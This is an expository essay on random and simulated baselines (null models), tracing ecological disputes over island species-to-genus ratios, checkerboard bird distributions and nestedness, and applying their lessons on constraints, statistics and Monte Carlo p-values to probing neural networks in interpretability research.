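# When matching or beating a random or simulated baseline supports a claim about mechanism

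## What a baseline comparison is and what it can be asked to show

A baseline comparison tests a claim about a hidden cause. A researcher measures the same feature in real data and in data that lack the proposed cause, then checks whether the measurements differ. Ecologists have argued over the method since the 1970s. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks now use it too, and face many of the same difficulties.

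An early case concerns islands, which usually have fewer species per genus (a group of closely related species) than the mainland. In 1946 the ecologist Charles Elton attributed low ratios to competition. He reasoned that species of one genus need similar things, so where space is short one drives the others out.

A small sample of species, however, has a low species-to-genus ratio whether or not the species compete. Suppose a mainland has 100 species, two in each of 50 genera, which gives a ratio of 2. Ten species drawn at random will come from about 9.5 genera on average, a ratio of roughly 1.05, and fifty will come from about 37.6, a ratio of 1.33. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, traces this kind of calculation to 1929, when Maillefer drew plant species from a deck of shuffled cards to find how many genera a small community should contain. Statistical models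 and computer simulations later gave the same result for animals, and ecologists overlooked the work for several decades.

In 1970 Daniel Simberloff made the comparison for a large collection of island records. Williams (1982) describes the procedure in *Species-Area and Similar Relationships of Insects and Vascular Plants*. For each island, Simberloff took the list of species in the presumed source of its colonists, drew 100 random sets, each with as many species as the island had, and averaged their species-to-genus ratios. Real islands generally came out slightly above the random average, which is the opposite of what competition predicts. Simberloff proposed that species of one genus tend to share ecological needs and an ability to disperse, so an island that one species can reach and live on is likely to receive its relatives too.

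Williams re-examined the land-bird figures and found that the excess was clear only on islands with more than 25 species, where 40 islands lay above the random average and 7 below. On smaller islands colonisation looked random, although the result depended heavily on the source list. Three of 24 islands exceeded the random average when the main Shetland island was the source, but 17 did when Britain was. How to construct the random sets later became the subject of a long dispute over island birds. Williams also found the familiar rise in species per genus with island size among insects on New Zealand's southern islands, from 1.00 on the tiny Bounty Islands to 1.53 on the much larger Aucklands, but did not attribute it to competition. The 15 insect species on the Bountys belong to 15 different families, and one would not expect competition between close relatives to extend to the family level.

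Researchers still use the species-to-genus ratio. Watanabe and Maesako (2021), in *Co-occurrence pattern of congeneric tree species provides conflicting evidence*, recorded 42 tree species from 31 genera and 20 shrub species from 19 genera in a forest in Nara, Japan. They tested each ratio against 1:1, and only the tree ratio differed significantly. They suggested that the low shrub ratio might imply competition, but warned that the ratio falls in small communities regardless. The warning deserves more weight because a gap of this size between trees and shrubs can arise without competition. In the imaginary mainland above, 42 random species come from about 33 genera and 20 random species from about 18.

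A pattern is the regularity that someone wants to explain, which in the island case is the low number of species per genus. A mechanism is the set of parts and causal steps that produce the pattern. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. Competition would qualify, with plants or birds as the entities and taking up space and food as the activities. The test statistic is the single number that measures the pattern, here the ratio of species to genera.

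A randomised baseline, which ecologists call a null model, is a collection of data sets made by shuffling or random drawing so that the proposed mechanism is absent. Simberloff's random sets are an example. Each had the same number of species as the real island and came from a real source list, so the sets were only partly random. Gotelli stresses that the data need only be random with respect to the mechanism under test. A researcher typically generates a thousand or more such data sets, computes the statistic for each, and checks how far out in the resulting spread the real value lies.

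Unlike a random baseline, a simulated baseline deliberately includes a mechanism. For example, one could write a program in which species arrive on an island at random and each newcomer has some chance of eliminating a resident species of its own genus, and then compare the program's ratios with the real ones.

### Three inferences

Researchers draw three conclusions from comparisons of this kind:

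- The data differ from a randomised baseline, so the mechanism that the baseline leaves out is at work.
- The data match a randomised baseline, so that mechanism is not at work.
- The data match a simulation of mechanism M, so M is at work.

A difference from a randomised baseline indicates that the baseline lacks something, but not necessarily what the researcher had in mind. Simberloff's islands differed from random draws, and a researcher who ignored the direction of the difference could have mistaken it for evidence of competition. Gotelli therefore treats a difference as some evidence for a mechanism, but never as proof.

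A match with a randomised baseline can hide a mechanism that is present. Williams quotes a later paper in which Simberloff conceded this about the ratio of species to genera on islands. Good colonisers from the same genus raise the ratio, competition lowers it, and the stronger tendency could mask a real but weaker one. If the two were equally strong, the islands would look random even though both processes were operating.

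Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern in a simulation, which is called equifinality. A simulation that includes competition might reproduce the ratios on small islands very well, but random draws without competition also reproduce them.

### How far a result should move an opinion

There is a simple rule for how much any of these results is worth. A result favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In symbols, for hypotheses A and B,

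odds of A to B after the result = odds before × P(result if A) / P(result if B).

Suppose the data match the randomised baseline with probability 0.95 when the mechanism is absent and 0.70 when it is present. This test is weak because the mechanism usually leaves no visible trace. A match favours absence by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which raises the probability of absence from 50% to only 58%. If the mechanism were easier to detect, and a match had a probability of only 0.05 when it was present, a match would favour absence by a factor of 19 and raise the probability of absence from 50% to 95%.

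| | Probability of a match, mechanism absent | Probability of a match, mechanism present | Even odds after a match | Even odds after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% absent | 86% present |
| Strong test | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% absent | 95% present |

In the weak test, a mismatch is much stronger evidence than a match, because it is six times as likely with the mechanism (0.30) as without it (0.05). This asymmetry is common in significance tests, because researchers set the rate of false alarms at 5% by convention but often leave the chance of detecting a real effect to luck and sample size. The table assumes that the only possibilities are the mechanism and its absence. If something else could have caused the mismatch, the 86% is too high.

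How confident someone should be after a test also depends on how confident they were before it. An ecologist who is 90% sure that competition operates, and then sees a match in the weak test, should still be about 87% sure.

The rule also applies to simulations. If a simulation of M matches the data, the match supports M over a rival mechanism only to the extent that it was more probable under M than under the rival. If that probability is 0.9 under both, the ratio is 1 and the match favors neither mechanism, however close the fit.

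The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to the law of likelihood in Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). Suppose someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. This result has a probability of 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is ordinary, so the law says the card favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Whatever card turns up, it will favour a trick deck made entirely of that card by the same factor. The statistician Richard Royall, who defended the law, accepted this consequence but held that the objection confuses evidence with belief. In his view, the card does support the trick deck, and we stay unconvinced because we thought trick decks very unlikely beforehand. Mayo answers that a hypothesis built to fit the data may deserve less credit than the same hypothesis stated in advance, even if it was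 plausible beforehand.

Mayo seems right about this, and the point applies directly to simulations, which usually have settings that a modeller can adjust. But the ratio is still useful if one applies it to the whole procedure, so that the result is "the modeller adjusted the settings and obtained a match". If the settings are flexible enough, that result is nearly certain whether or not M is real, and the ratio falls to about 1. A match that the modeller predicted before seeing the data can be much stronger evidence.

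### Four strengths of claim

People who disagree about a baseline comparison are often defending claims of different strength. From weakest to strongest, these are:

1. There is a pattern to explain.
2. A given process contributes to the pattern.
3. That process dominates the others.
4. This specific mechanism produces the pattern.

A randomised baseline is best suited to testing whether there is a pattern to explain. Random draws reproduced the low ratio on small islands, so that ratio needed no biological explanation, but the excess on larger islands did. Showing that a particular process contributes is harder, because the baseline has to leave out that process and keep everything else that could affect the statistic.

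A claim of dominance requires still more, because the baseline must accurately describe what would happen without the process. Random drawing is a reasonable way to remove competition from the data, but it poorly describes how birds reach islands, since species differ in how far they fly and what they eat. If the draws fit well, the data no longer support the case for competition, but they do not show that chance determines which birds live where.

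To support a claim about a specific mechanism, a researcher has to rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern. Simberloff's explanation has two parts, shared dispersal and shared ecological needs, and either would raise the number of species per genus, so the ratio cannot separate them. Researchers might be able to separate them by introducing species to islands they had not reached and seeing whether they survived.

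### Neural networks and what researchers look for inside them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a very large number of simple calculations. Its smallest working part, a unit, multiplies each number it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2. A common function replaces negative totals with zero, so the unit passes on 0. The weights are set by training, which adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs improve on some measure, such as how well it predicts the next word of a text.

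An activation is the number that a unit outputs for a particular input. Weights stay the same after training, but activations change with every sentence or picture. Researchers can record every activation, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, each later layer works on what earlier layers pass on, and the last layer gives the output. Because of this ordering, a researcher can ask at what stage information becomes available, for example whether it is possible to tell from the activations in the fifth layer that a sentence is in the past tense.

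Before training begins, a program sets the network's weights to random numbers, a step called random initialisation. The network then has its full architecture but has learned nothing. Different inputs still produce different activations, so the network retains information about the input. A network in this state can serve as a baseline, as random draws of species did for islands.

Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained network produces its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanistic branch as a set of techniques for explaining a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Researchers differ in their ambitions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) sets out a talk in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained why his team had given up the goal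 of completely reverse-engineering a model in favour of work that it can test on current models.

Claims about networks also rise in strength, and Hu and colleagues separate several steps. Information may be present in the activations without the network using it; for example, language models can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. A part may also affect the output while its job remains unclear. Their example is zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence one brain region, yet recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. Even when researchers know what each part does, they still need to work out how the parts depend on one another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of one tool for breaking activations into simpler pieces,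 adds that a mechanistic claim must concern the computation that the unmodified model uses, because an intervention can succeed by opening a route that the model does not normally take.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar cases from interpretability, where methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends running each method on both the trained network and the same architecture with randomised weights, then testing whether the results differ.

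## Building a randomised baseline

Anyone who randomises data has to decide which features to keep fixed, and these are called constraints. Simberloff did not constrain his random draws to reflect that some birds are common and others rare, and his result might have changed if he had. Ecologists' longest argument about which constraints to use has been over the birds of islands near New Guinea.

### Birds that never share an island

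In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond published a study of birds on New Guinea and nearby islands, especially the Bismarck Archipelago. He proposed several "assembly rules" about which species can live together, including a rule that certain pairs never share an island. Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove and the bar-tailed cuckoo-dove, for example, are ecologically similar and have overlapping ranges, but no island in the Bismarcks has both. On a map, the islands occupied by each species in such a pair are interspersed like the squares of a checkerboard. Diamond attributed this pattern to competition for limited resources.

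In 1979 Edward Connor and Simberloff objected that some pairs of species would share no island even if every species settled independently of the others. Their data included the birds of Vanuatu, where 56 species live on 28 islands. If one species lives on 3 of those islands and another on 4, and all the islands suit them equally, the chance that they share none is about 62%. With 1,540 pairs of species, we should expect many to share no island by chance.

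To find out how many, they generated random archipelagos under three constraints, which Zhang (2020), in *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing*, sets out:

- Island totals: each island has as many species as it has in reality.
- Species totals: each species lives on as many islands as it does in reality.
- The range rule: each species lives only on islands whose number of species falls within the range where it really occurs. A bird found only on islands with 10 to 20 species cannot land on an island with 5.

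The real patterns resembled the random ones, and Connor and Simberloff concluded that there was no strong reason to appeal to competition.

### The matrix and the swap algorithm

Both sides work with a presence-absence matrix, a table with a row for each species and a column for each island. A 1 means that the species lives on the island and a 0 means that it does not. Zhang gives a small example:

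| Species | Island A | Island B | Island C | Island D | Species total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Island total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Species a and b meet on island A, and b and c meet on island D. Species a and c never meet.

The swap algorithm shuffles such a table without changing any total. It finds two species and two islands where each species occupies a different one of the islands but not the other, and then swaps the species between those islands. Here a is on A but not B, and c is on B but not A. After the swap, a lives on B and C while c lives on A and D. Each species still has two islands, and each island still has its original number of species. Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, made 1,000 swaps to get well away from the real matrix, then recorded the matrix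 after each further swap.

One can count the pairs that never meet, but a single stray bird is enough to remove a pair from the count. Stone and Roberts, in *The checkerboard score and species distributions*, introduced a more forgiving statistic, the C-score. If species i lives on Rᵢ islands, species j lives on Rⱼ, and they share S, the score for the pair is

(Rᵢ − S)(Rⱼ − S),

and the C-score of the matrix is the average over all pairs. A high score means that species tend to live apart. In the example, a and b score (2 − 1)(2 − 1) = 1, b and c also score 1, and a and c score (2 − 0)(2 − 0) = 4, so the C-score is 2.

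### Fifteen possible archipelagos

The example is small enough to list every matrix with the same totals. Islands A and D have two species each, which makes four places for three species, so at least one species must live on both. There are two cases:

- Two species live on both A and D. The remaining species must live on B and C, and it can be any of the three, so there are 3 matrices. The species on B and C meets neither of the others, which gives two pairs that never meet.
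- Exactly one species lives on both A and D. There are 3 choices for it. Of the other two species, one takes A and the other D (2 ways), and one takes B and the other C (2 ways), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 matrices. Those two species never meet, but each meets the species on A and D.

That makes 15 matrices, 12 with one pair of species that never meets and 3 with two such pairs. At least one pair must never meet, because there are three pairs and species can meet only on islands A and D, with one pair on each. The separation of a and c therefore needs no special explanation if the totals are taken as given.

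Now suppose the baseline keeps only the species totals. Each species may live on any two of the four islands, which it can do in 6 ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 matrices. We can count those in which every pair meets by placing the species in turn. The first can be placed in any of 6 ways. If the second lives on the same two islands (1 way), the third can be placed in 5 ways that meet both. If the second shares just one island with the first (4 ways), the third can be placed in 4. Every pair therefore meets in 6 × (1 × 5 + 4 × 4) = 126 matrices. At least one pair fails to meet in the other 90, so the probability of this is 90/216, or 0.42.

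The same kind of counting gives the remaining entries below. In the first row, only the total of six presences is fixed, so a species may end up on no island.

| What the baseline keeps | Possible matrices | Probability that at least one pair never meets | Probability that a and c never meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of presences | 924 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Species totals | 216 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Species and island totals | 15 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
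| Both totals and the range rule | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding constraints does not move the probabilities steadily in one direction. The C-score also depends on the constraints, averaging 1.33 over the 216 matrices and 2.13 over the 15. The real value is 2, which suggests that species live further apart than chance predicts on the first baseline and closer together on the second. Neither difference means much with three species, but the direction depends entirely on whether one keeps the island totals.

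The list of 15 also shows a flaw in simple versions of the swap algorithm. A matrix with one separated pair has 6 possible swaps, and a matrix with two has 8. A program that swaps at every step therefore spends 25% of its time on the three matrices with two separated pairs, although they are only 20% of the total. Such a program favours high C-scores in general, because a pair's score equals the number of swaps available between the two species. A later version, the trial-swap, picks rows and columns at random and counts the current matrix again when no swap is possible, which makes all matrices equally likely in the long run.

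### Competition hidden in the constraints

Zhang counts seven criticisms in Diamond and Michael Gilpin's 1982 reply. One of the two most discussed, according to Zhang, is that competition may already have shaped the species totals and ranges that Connor and Simberloff kept. If so, their random archipelagos contained some of the effect they were supposed to lack.

The last row of the table shows how this can happen. Species b lives only on islands with two species, so the range rule confines it to A and D. That leaves one place on each of the four islands, so a and c can never share an island. The random matrices will show this separation every time, whatever keeps a and c apart in reality, so the test cannot detect competition between them.

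Keeping the species totals is less of a problem, although it depends on how the competition turns out. If two species that cannot live together compete for ten equally suitable islands and each ends up with five, a baseline that keeps these totals will separate them completely only once in 252 shuffles, so the real pattern stands out. If one species drives the other off all but one island, the totals are nine and one, and the same baseline separates them once in ten. Competition was at least as strong in the second case, but the test cannot detect most of its effect because that effect is almost entirely in the totals, which the baseline keeps.

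Gotelli defends keeping the species totals because, in his view, this lets species settle at random with respect to one another, as a test of interactions requires, without assuming that all species are equally widespread. He also found that a baseline with both totals fixed could still detect separation after he randomly rearranged about half of an artificial checkerboard. This answers the claim that fixed totals hide all competition, but it does not help with the case of nine islands and one. Zhang points out that every baseline needs some constraints, so the worry never fully goes away, and ecologists still disagree about whether it invalidates such tests.

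### Dilution by unrelated species

The other criticism was that Connor and Simberloff had compared all the birds at once. Competition is most likely within a guild, a group of species that use similar resources. A pigeon and a kingfisher may not occur together for many reasons, but competition for food is unlikely to be one of them. If most pairs are like this, they dilute any effect among the few that compete.

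Species counts from Vanuatu support this criticism. In *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013) count only 12 same-genus pairs among the 1,540 in Vanuatu. Even if competition had separated all 12, it would have affected less than 1% of the pairs. Sixty-one pairs never shared an island, and all of them combined species from different genera. The Vanuatu data could therefore show that separated pairs arise without competition between close relatives, but they included none of the separated pairs of close relatives that interested Diamond.

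Simberloff and his colleagues accepted the criticism and later confined their tests to related species, but such tests do not always find evidence of competition. *Co-occurrence of Australian land birds* (Gotelli, Buckley and Wiens, 1997) examined 28 groups of related birds in blocks of one degree of latitude and longitude. In most groups, species occurred in the same blocks more often than expected. These blocks are roughly 100 km across, so the birds could still have avoided each other within them.

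### Too few constraints and too many

Nested patterns show most clearly how much a baseline's constraints matter. An archipelago is nested when the species on a poor island are a subset of those on richer ones. In 1993 Wirt Atmar and Bruce Patterson attributed nestedness to extinctions that remove species in a regular order, and tested the idea against a baseline that scattered species freely over all the islands. Gotelli and Ulrich, in *Statistical challenges in null model analysis*, report that most real matrices look significantly nested under free shuffling, but only about 10% do when the baseline preserves both the number of species at each site and the number of sites each species occupies.

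Free shuffling removes too much. It makes all species about equally common and all islands about equally suitable, so it removes the effect of orderly extinction along with every other possible cause of nestedness. Even if no species has ever gone extinct, widespread species will turn up on most poor islands, and rich islands will have most of the species. A difference from free shuffling is therefore evidence that species or islands differ. Linking it to extinction requires a baseline that keeps those differences.

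But the 10% may be too low. If extinctions made some species rare and left some islands with few species, they helped to create the totals. In an extreme case, three species live on three, two and one of three islands, and the islands have three, two and one species. Only one matrix has these totals, and it is perfectly nested. Every shuffle therefore returns the original data, and the test will find nothing regardless of what caused the pattern.

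Too few constraints therefore tend to produce false positives, and too many tend to produce false negatives by removing the effect under test. Gotelli and Ulrich prefer to guard against false positives. They argue that most ecologists would not want to invoke a biological mechanism if a simple random model without it gives the same pattern, and that caution is sensible when the data come from observation rather than controlled experiments. This preference is reasonable for someone who wants to establish that a pattern exists, but a match with a strict baseline is then weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

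Gotelli's finches from the West Indies show both problems in real data. He had records of 17 species on 19 islands, and compared them with nine baselines that treated each set of totals in one of three ways: keeping it exactly, keeping it on average, or ignoring it. Three of the nine are enough to show the range:

| | Pairs that never meet | C-score |
|---|---|---|
| Real finches | 91 | 3.79 |
| Average when the baseline keeps only the number of presences | 71.2 | 7.21 |
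| Average when it keeps species totals | 94.9 | 2.93 |
| Average when it keeps species and island totals | 89.3 | 2.75 |

Compared with free shuffling, the finches have far more pairs that never meet, which suggests that they live apart, but a far lower C-score, which suggests that they live together. The contradiction comes from the baseline. Some real finches live on a single island and others are widespread, but free shuffling gives each species about three islands. Pairs then meet more often, but they also have more unshared islands, which raise the C-score. When the baseline keeps the number of islands per species and the number of species per island, the C-score is significantly high and the number of pairs that never meet is unremarkable, so the finches do tend to live apart, but not usually completely.

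A constraint can also cause a false positive if it preserves a chance feature of the data. Gotelli's other data set came from a small grid of 25 pitfall traps in a Virginia field, and 13 of the traps caught no ants. One baseline placed species in each trap in proportion to the number of species it had caught, so the empty traps always stayed empty. The simulated species were crowded into the other 12 traps and often occurred together, which made the real species seem to avoid each other. The real C-score was 2.07, against an average of 1.67 in the random matrices. When every trap had an equal chance of receiving a species, the average was 2.15 and the apparent avoidance disappeared. The traps were identical and close together, so there was little reason to treat the empty ones as unsuitable for ants. For islands, which differ greatly in size and habitat, Gotelli recommends keeping the totals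 for each site.

### Ninety-six communities

Early arguments about assembly rules relied on reanalyses of a handful of archipelagos. *Species Co-occurrence* (Gotelli and McCabe 2002) covers 96 published matrices of plants and animals, with sites ranging from quarter-square-metre plots to large islands. Most of the original researchers had only wanted to list species, so they were unlikely to have selected places where competition was strong. Gotelli and McCabe used the swap algorithm to make 1,000 random matrices for each real one, keeping both sets of totals but not the range rule.

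To combine results from such different places, they computed a standardised effect size, which is the real statistic minus the average of the random ones, divided by the standard deviation of the random ones. A value of 2 means the real statistic is two standard deviations above the random average. If species settled independently, the effect sizes should average about zero.

| Statistic | Prediction from Diamond's rules | Average effect size |
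|---|---|---|
| C-score | Above zero | 2.63 |
| Pairs that never meet | Above zero | 1.25 |
| Different combinations of species | Below zero | −0.63 |

All three averages differed from zero in the predicted direction (p < 0.001 for each). The C-score effect is large enough that a typical matrix would differ noticeably from the baseline on its own, while the other two effects are smaller and only detectable across many matrices. Because the baseline fixed both totals, the study is also evidence against the idea that a strict baseline will always make nature look random.

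Effects were larger among birds, mammals and plants than among reptiles, fish and most invertebrates, with ants as an exception. Gotelli and McCabe suggest that animals with high energy needs might compete more, but also note that the invertebrate lists often mixed species with little in common. Such mixing would dilute the effect and so account for the difference.

The study established that species usually occur together less often than expected by chance, but not why. Two species may need different habitats, or they may have evolved in different places and never spread into each other's range. The baseline keeps no information about habitat or history, so it removes all these causes along with competition. Gotelli and McCabe say that separating the explanations would require data on both habitat and history.

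### Adding geography

The dispute returned to Diamond's own birds after he and Ernst Mayr published bird records for the Bismarcks and the Solomon Islands in 2001. By then both sides were using random matrices. In *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species*, Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2009) compared the number of islands each pair of species shared with the number it shared in a million random matrices. Pairs from the same genus were more likely than other pairs to share unusually few islands, and pairs that were unusual in one archipelago were generally also unusual in the other. They concluded that pattern can be distinguished unequivocally from chance.

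Connor and colleagues answered in 2013 that a matrix does not record where the islands are. If one species lives only in the north of an archipelago and another only in the south, they will share no islands, even though their islands do not alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. A barrier to dispersal would explain the separation just as well as competition. They therefore counted a pair as a true checkerboard only if it met three conditions: the species never shared an island, both occurred in at least one of the same island groups, and their ranges overlapped more than expected by chance. They measured each range by drawing the smallest convex outline around all the islands where the species lived. For the Bismarcks and Solomons, they also constrained the random matrices to place each species only in island groups where it occurs.

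In the Bismarcks, 102 pairs of species belonged to the same genus, and 27 of them never shared an island. Of those 27, 17 had ranges that did not overlap. Two of the other ten overlapped more than the random average, but neither did so clearly enough to pass a lenient test that allowed false positives 20% of the time. In the Solomons, 23 of 97 such pairs never shared an island. Only four of the 23 had overlapping ranges, and none of the four passed the test. Connor and colleagues estimated that their test for the Bismarcks would detect a true checkerboard about 54% of the time if there was one and 75% if there were three, so they acknowledged that it might have missed one or two.

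These results are compatible with the finding that related birds share unusually few islands. New species often form when a barrier divides a population, which leaves close relatives in different places whether or not they compete. The 2013 analysis makes geography a serious rival explanation for most of the separated pairs. But its extra constraint has the same weakness as the old range rule. If one bird had shut another out of an entire island group, the random matrices would never put the excluded bird there, and its absence would look like an effect of geography.

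In 2015, Diamond, Pimm and Sanderson made the related complaint that Connor and colleagues should have compared the birds' entire ranges instead of treating each archipelago separately, published maps, and considered vagrants (birds that reach an island but do not breed there). As an example, they argued that the map of the two cuckoo-doves plainly needed an explanation involving competition.

In response, Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2015) objected in *The Checkered History of Checkerboard Distributions* that the argument had begun 40 years earlier with looking at a map. The cuckoo-doves never shared an island and occurred in the same island group, but their ranges did not overlap significantly more than chance predicted. Connor and colleagues doubted that using entire ranges would change this, and said that nobody had done the analysis. Vagrants may fail to settle because too few arrive,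 the habitat is wrong or predators eat them.

Connor and colleagues are right that a map cannot show how often the same arrangement would arise by chance, but they seem too quick to dismiss vagrants. A vagrant shows that the species can reach the island, which weakens the explanation based on barriers, although it does not prove competition. Records of vagrants could therefore help decide whether a baseline should prevent a species from being placed on a particular island.

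### Deciding what to keep

Researchers face the same decisions with any system they can partly randomise. Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read the tense of a sentence from the activations in a network's fifth layer. The probe succeeds, and the researcher claims that the network learned to represent tense during its training. A suitable baseline removes only what the network's training produced. The following procedure works for both birds and networks.

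1. State the process under test and what it should change. Competition should make similar species meet less often than they would if they settled independently. Training should make tense easier to read from the fifth layer.

2. List everything else that could affect the statistic. For birds this includes how widespread each species is, how many species each island can support, and which islands a species can reach. For the network it includes the architecture, the sentences, the size of the weights, and the number of activations available to the probe.

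3. Keep the features that the process could not have caused. Competition did not determine the position of the islands, and training did not choose the architecture or the test sentences. Before keeping a feature, check that it is not an accident of sampling, like the empty ant traps.

4. If the process might have caused a feature, run one baseline that keeps it and another that does not. Species totals are such a feature for birds. For the network, the size of the weights is similar, because training changes it. The researcher can replace the trained weights with new random ones, which discards their sizes, or shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. If the probe works on the shuffled network and fails on the one with new weights, the sizes that training produced may be enough to explain the result, without any learned arrangement.

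5. Restrict the comparison to the parts where the process should act. For competition these are species with similar needs, and for the network they are the layer or components named in the claim. Choose them before looking at the results, since a search through many groups will turn up some unusual ones by luck.

6. Check that the randomisation can change the statistic. Under the range rule, species a and c could never meet. Some statistics depend only on the totals, such as the variance ratio, which measures how much the number of species varies between sites, and they stay exactly the same in every matrix with those totals. The equivalent mistake in an ordinary layered network would be to randomise only the layers after the fifth. The fifth layer's activations would not change, so the probe would do equally well no matter what training had done.

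7. Report every baseline, including those that gave unwelcome answers. Gotelli recommends trying several because it shows which assumption a result depends on, but he acknowledges that it also tempts researchers to search for the analysis that supports their view. Naming the main baseline in advance reduces the temptation. The others can then show, for example, that a pattern disappears as soon as the baseline keeps the island totals.

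## Choosing the statistic and computing the result

Two researchers can shuffle the same data in the same way and still disagree if they measure the pattern differently. Gotelli and Ulrich show this by testing a table of ten species on six sites for nestedness with three popular statistics. Discrepancy is the smallest number of gaps one would have to fill to make the table perfectly nested. Temperature adds up squared distances from the line that separates presences from absences in a perfectly nested table. NODF compares pairs of rows and pairs of columns, and averages how far the emptier member of each pair fits inside the fuller one.

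| Statistic | Value | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 3 | 0.01 | Nested |
| Temperature | 27.3 | 0.15 | Random |
| NODF | 41.1 | 0.01 | Anti-nested (less nested than the baseline) |

The contradiction appeared both when the baseline kept all the totals and when it scattered species freely, so a better baseline would not have resolved it. Gotelli and Ulrich found similar contradictions in 40 of 435 published matrices, which were significantly nested by discrepancy but significantly anti-nested by NODF. Only one matrix was nested by all three measures.

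The original definition of nestedness concerned only which species live on each site. Discrepancy measures this, while the other two statistics also measure whether the sites of a rare species are a subset of the sites of a common one. A researcher whose claim is about sites therefore has a reason to prefer discrepancy. They should choose it before seeing any p-values, because someone who computes all three statistics and reports a significant one could support either conclusion.

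### The p-value and its lower limit

Suppose a researcher makes B randomised copies of the data, and b of them have a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The added 1 stands for the real data. If the mechanism is absent and the baseline is right, the real value is one more draw from the null distribution, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 values. The probability that it ranks in the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1).

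Many programs leave out the 1 and report b/B. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. With 20 copies, b/B is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, instead of the intended 5%. The error is worse when there are many tests. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them has any effect. Corrections for multiple tests cannot remove these 30, because a p-value of zero is below any threshold the correction sets.

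The formula is exact only under the conditions that *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out. Roughly, the shuffles must all differ from one another and from the original. Most programs draw shuffles independently and may repeat some, in which case the formula gives a p-value that is too high. This error makes false positives less likely, and it is usually small when there are many possible shuffles.

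Because b cannot be negative, p cannot be less than 1/(B + 1). With 20 copies the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a result is significant at 5% only if the real data beat every copy. This limit matters more when a researcher runs several tests and corrects for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 12 tests the threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which requires at least 239 copies.

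| Number of tests | Corrected 5% threshold | Fewest copies that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 239 |
| 1,225 | 0.000041 | 24,499 |

Twelve is a realistic number because the standard version of BERT, a much-studied language model, has 12 layers. Some of the probing experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared BERT with 20 random networks. With only 20 networks and a Bonferroni correction, no layer could be significant, however much training had changed it. Even 100 random networks would be too few, since the lowest possible p-value would be 0.0099.

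A researcher who cannot run 239 random networks can combine the 12 tests into one by putting the layers on a common scale and comparing the trained network's largest result with the largest result from each random network. Nineteen random networks are enough to test at the 5% level whether any layer stands out.

Sometimes extra copies do not help, because the data allow few distinct arrangements. The three-species example in the previous section has only 15 possible matrices with the same totals, and three of them share the highest C-score (a measure of how much species tend to live apart). Even if the real matrix were one of those three, the p-value would be 3/15, or 0.20, so no arrangement with those totals could have been significant.

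### How large the difference is

A p-value measures how surprising a difference is, and says little about its size. Researchers therefore also report the standardised effect size from the previous section, which in symbols is

Z = (real value − mean of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies.

In the three-species example, the C-scores of the 15 matrices have a mean of 2.13 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The real score of 2 gives Z = −0.5, which is unremarkable.

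It is safer to calculate the p-value by counting copies and use Z to describe the difference, because null distributions are often lopsided or lumpy. In a bell-shaped distribution, Z is 2 or more only about 2% of the time, but the three matrices with the highest C-score have Z = 2.0 and make up 20% of the possibilities.

Effect sizes matter most when there is a lot of data. Gotelli and Ulrich warn that a test on a very large data set will always reject the baseline unless the baseline's own process generated the data. No shuffling procedure describes nature exactly, and with enough observations even a trivial inaccuracy becomes statistically significant. Early ecologists rarely had this problem because few of their tables had more than 100 sites. Modern species maps can have thousands of sites, and neural network researchers can record as many activations as they like.

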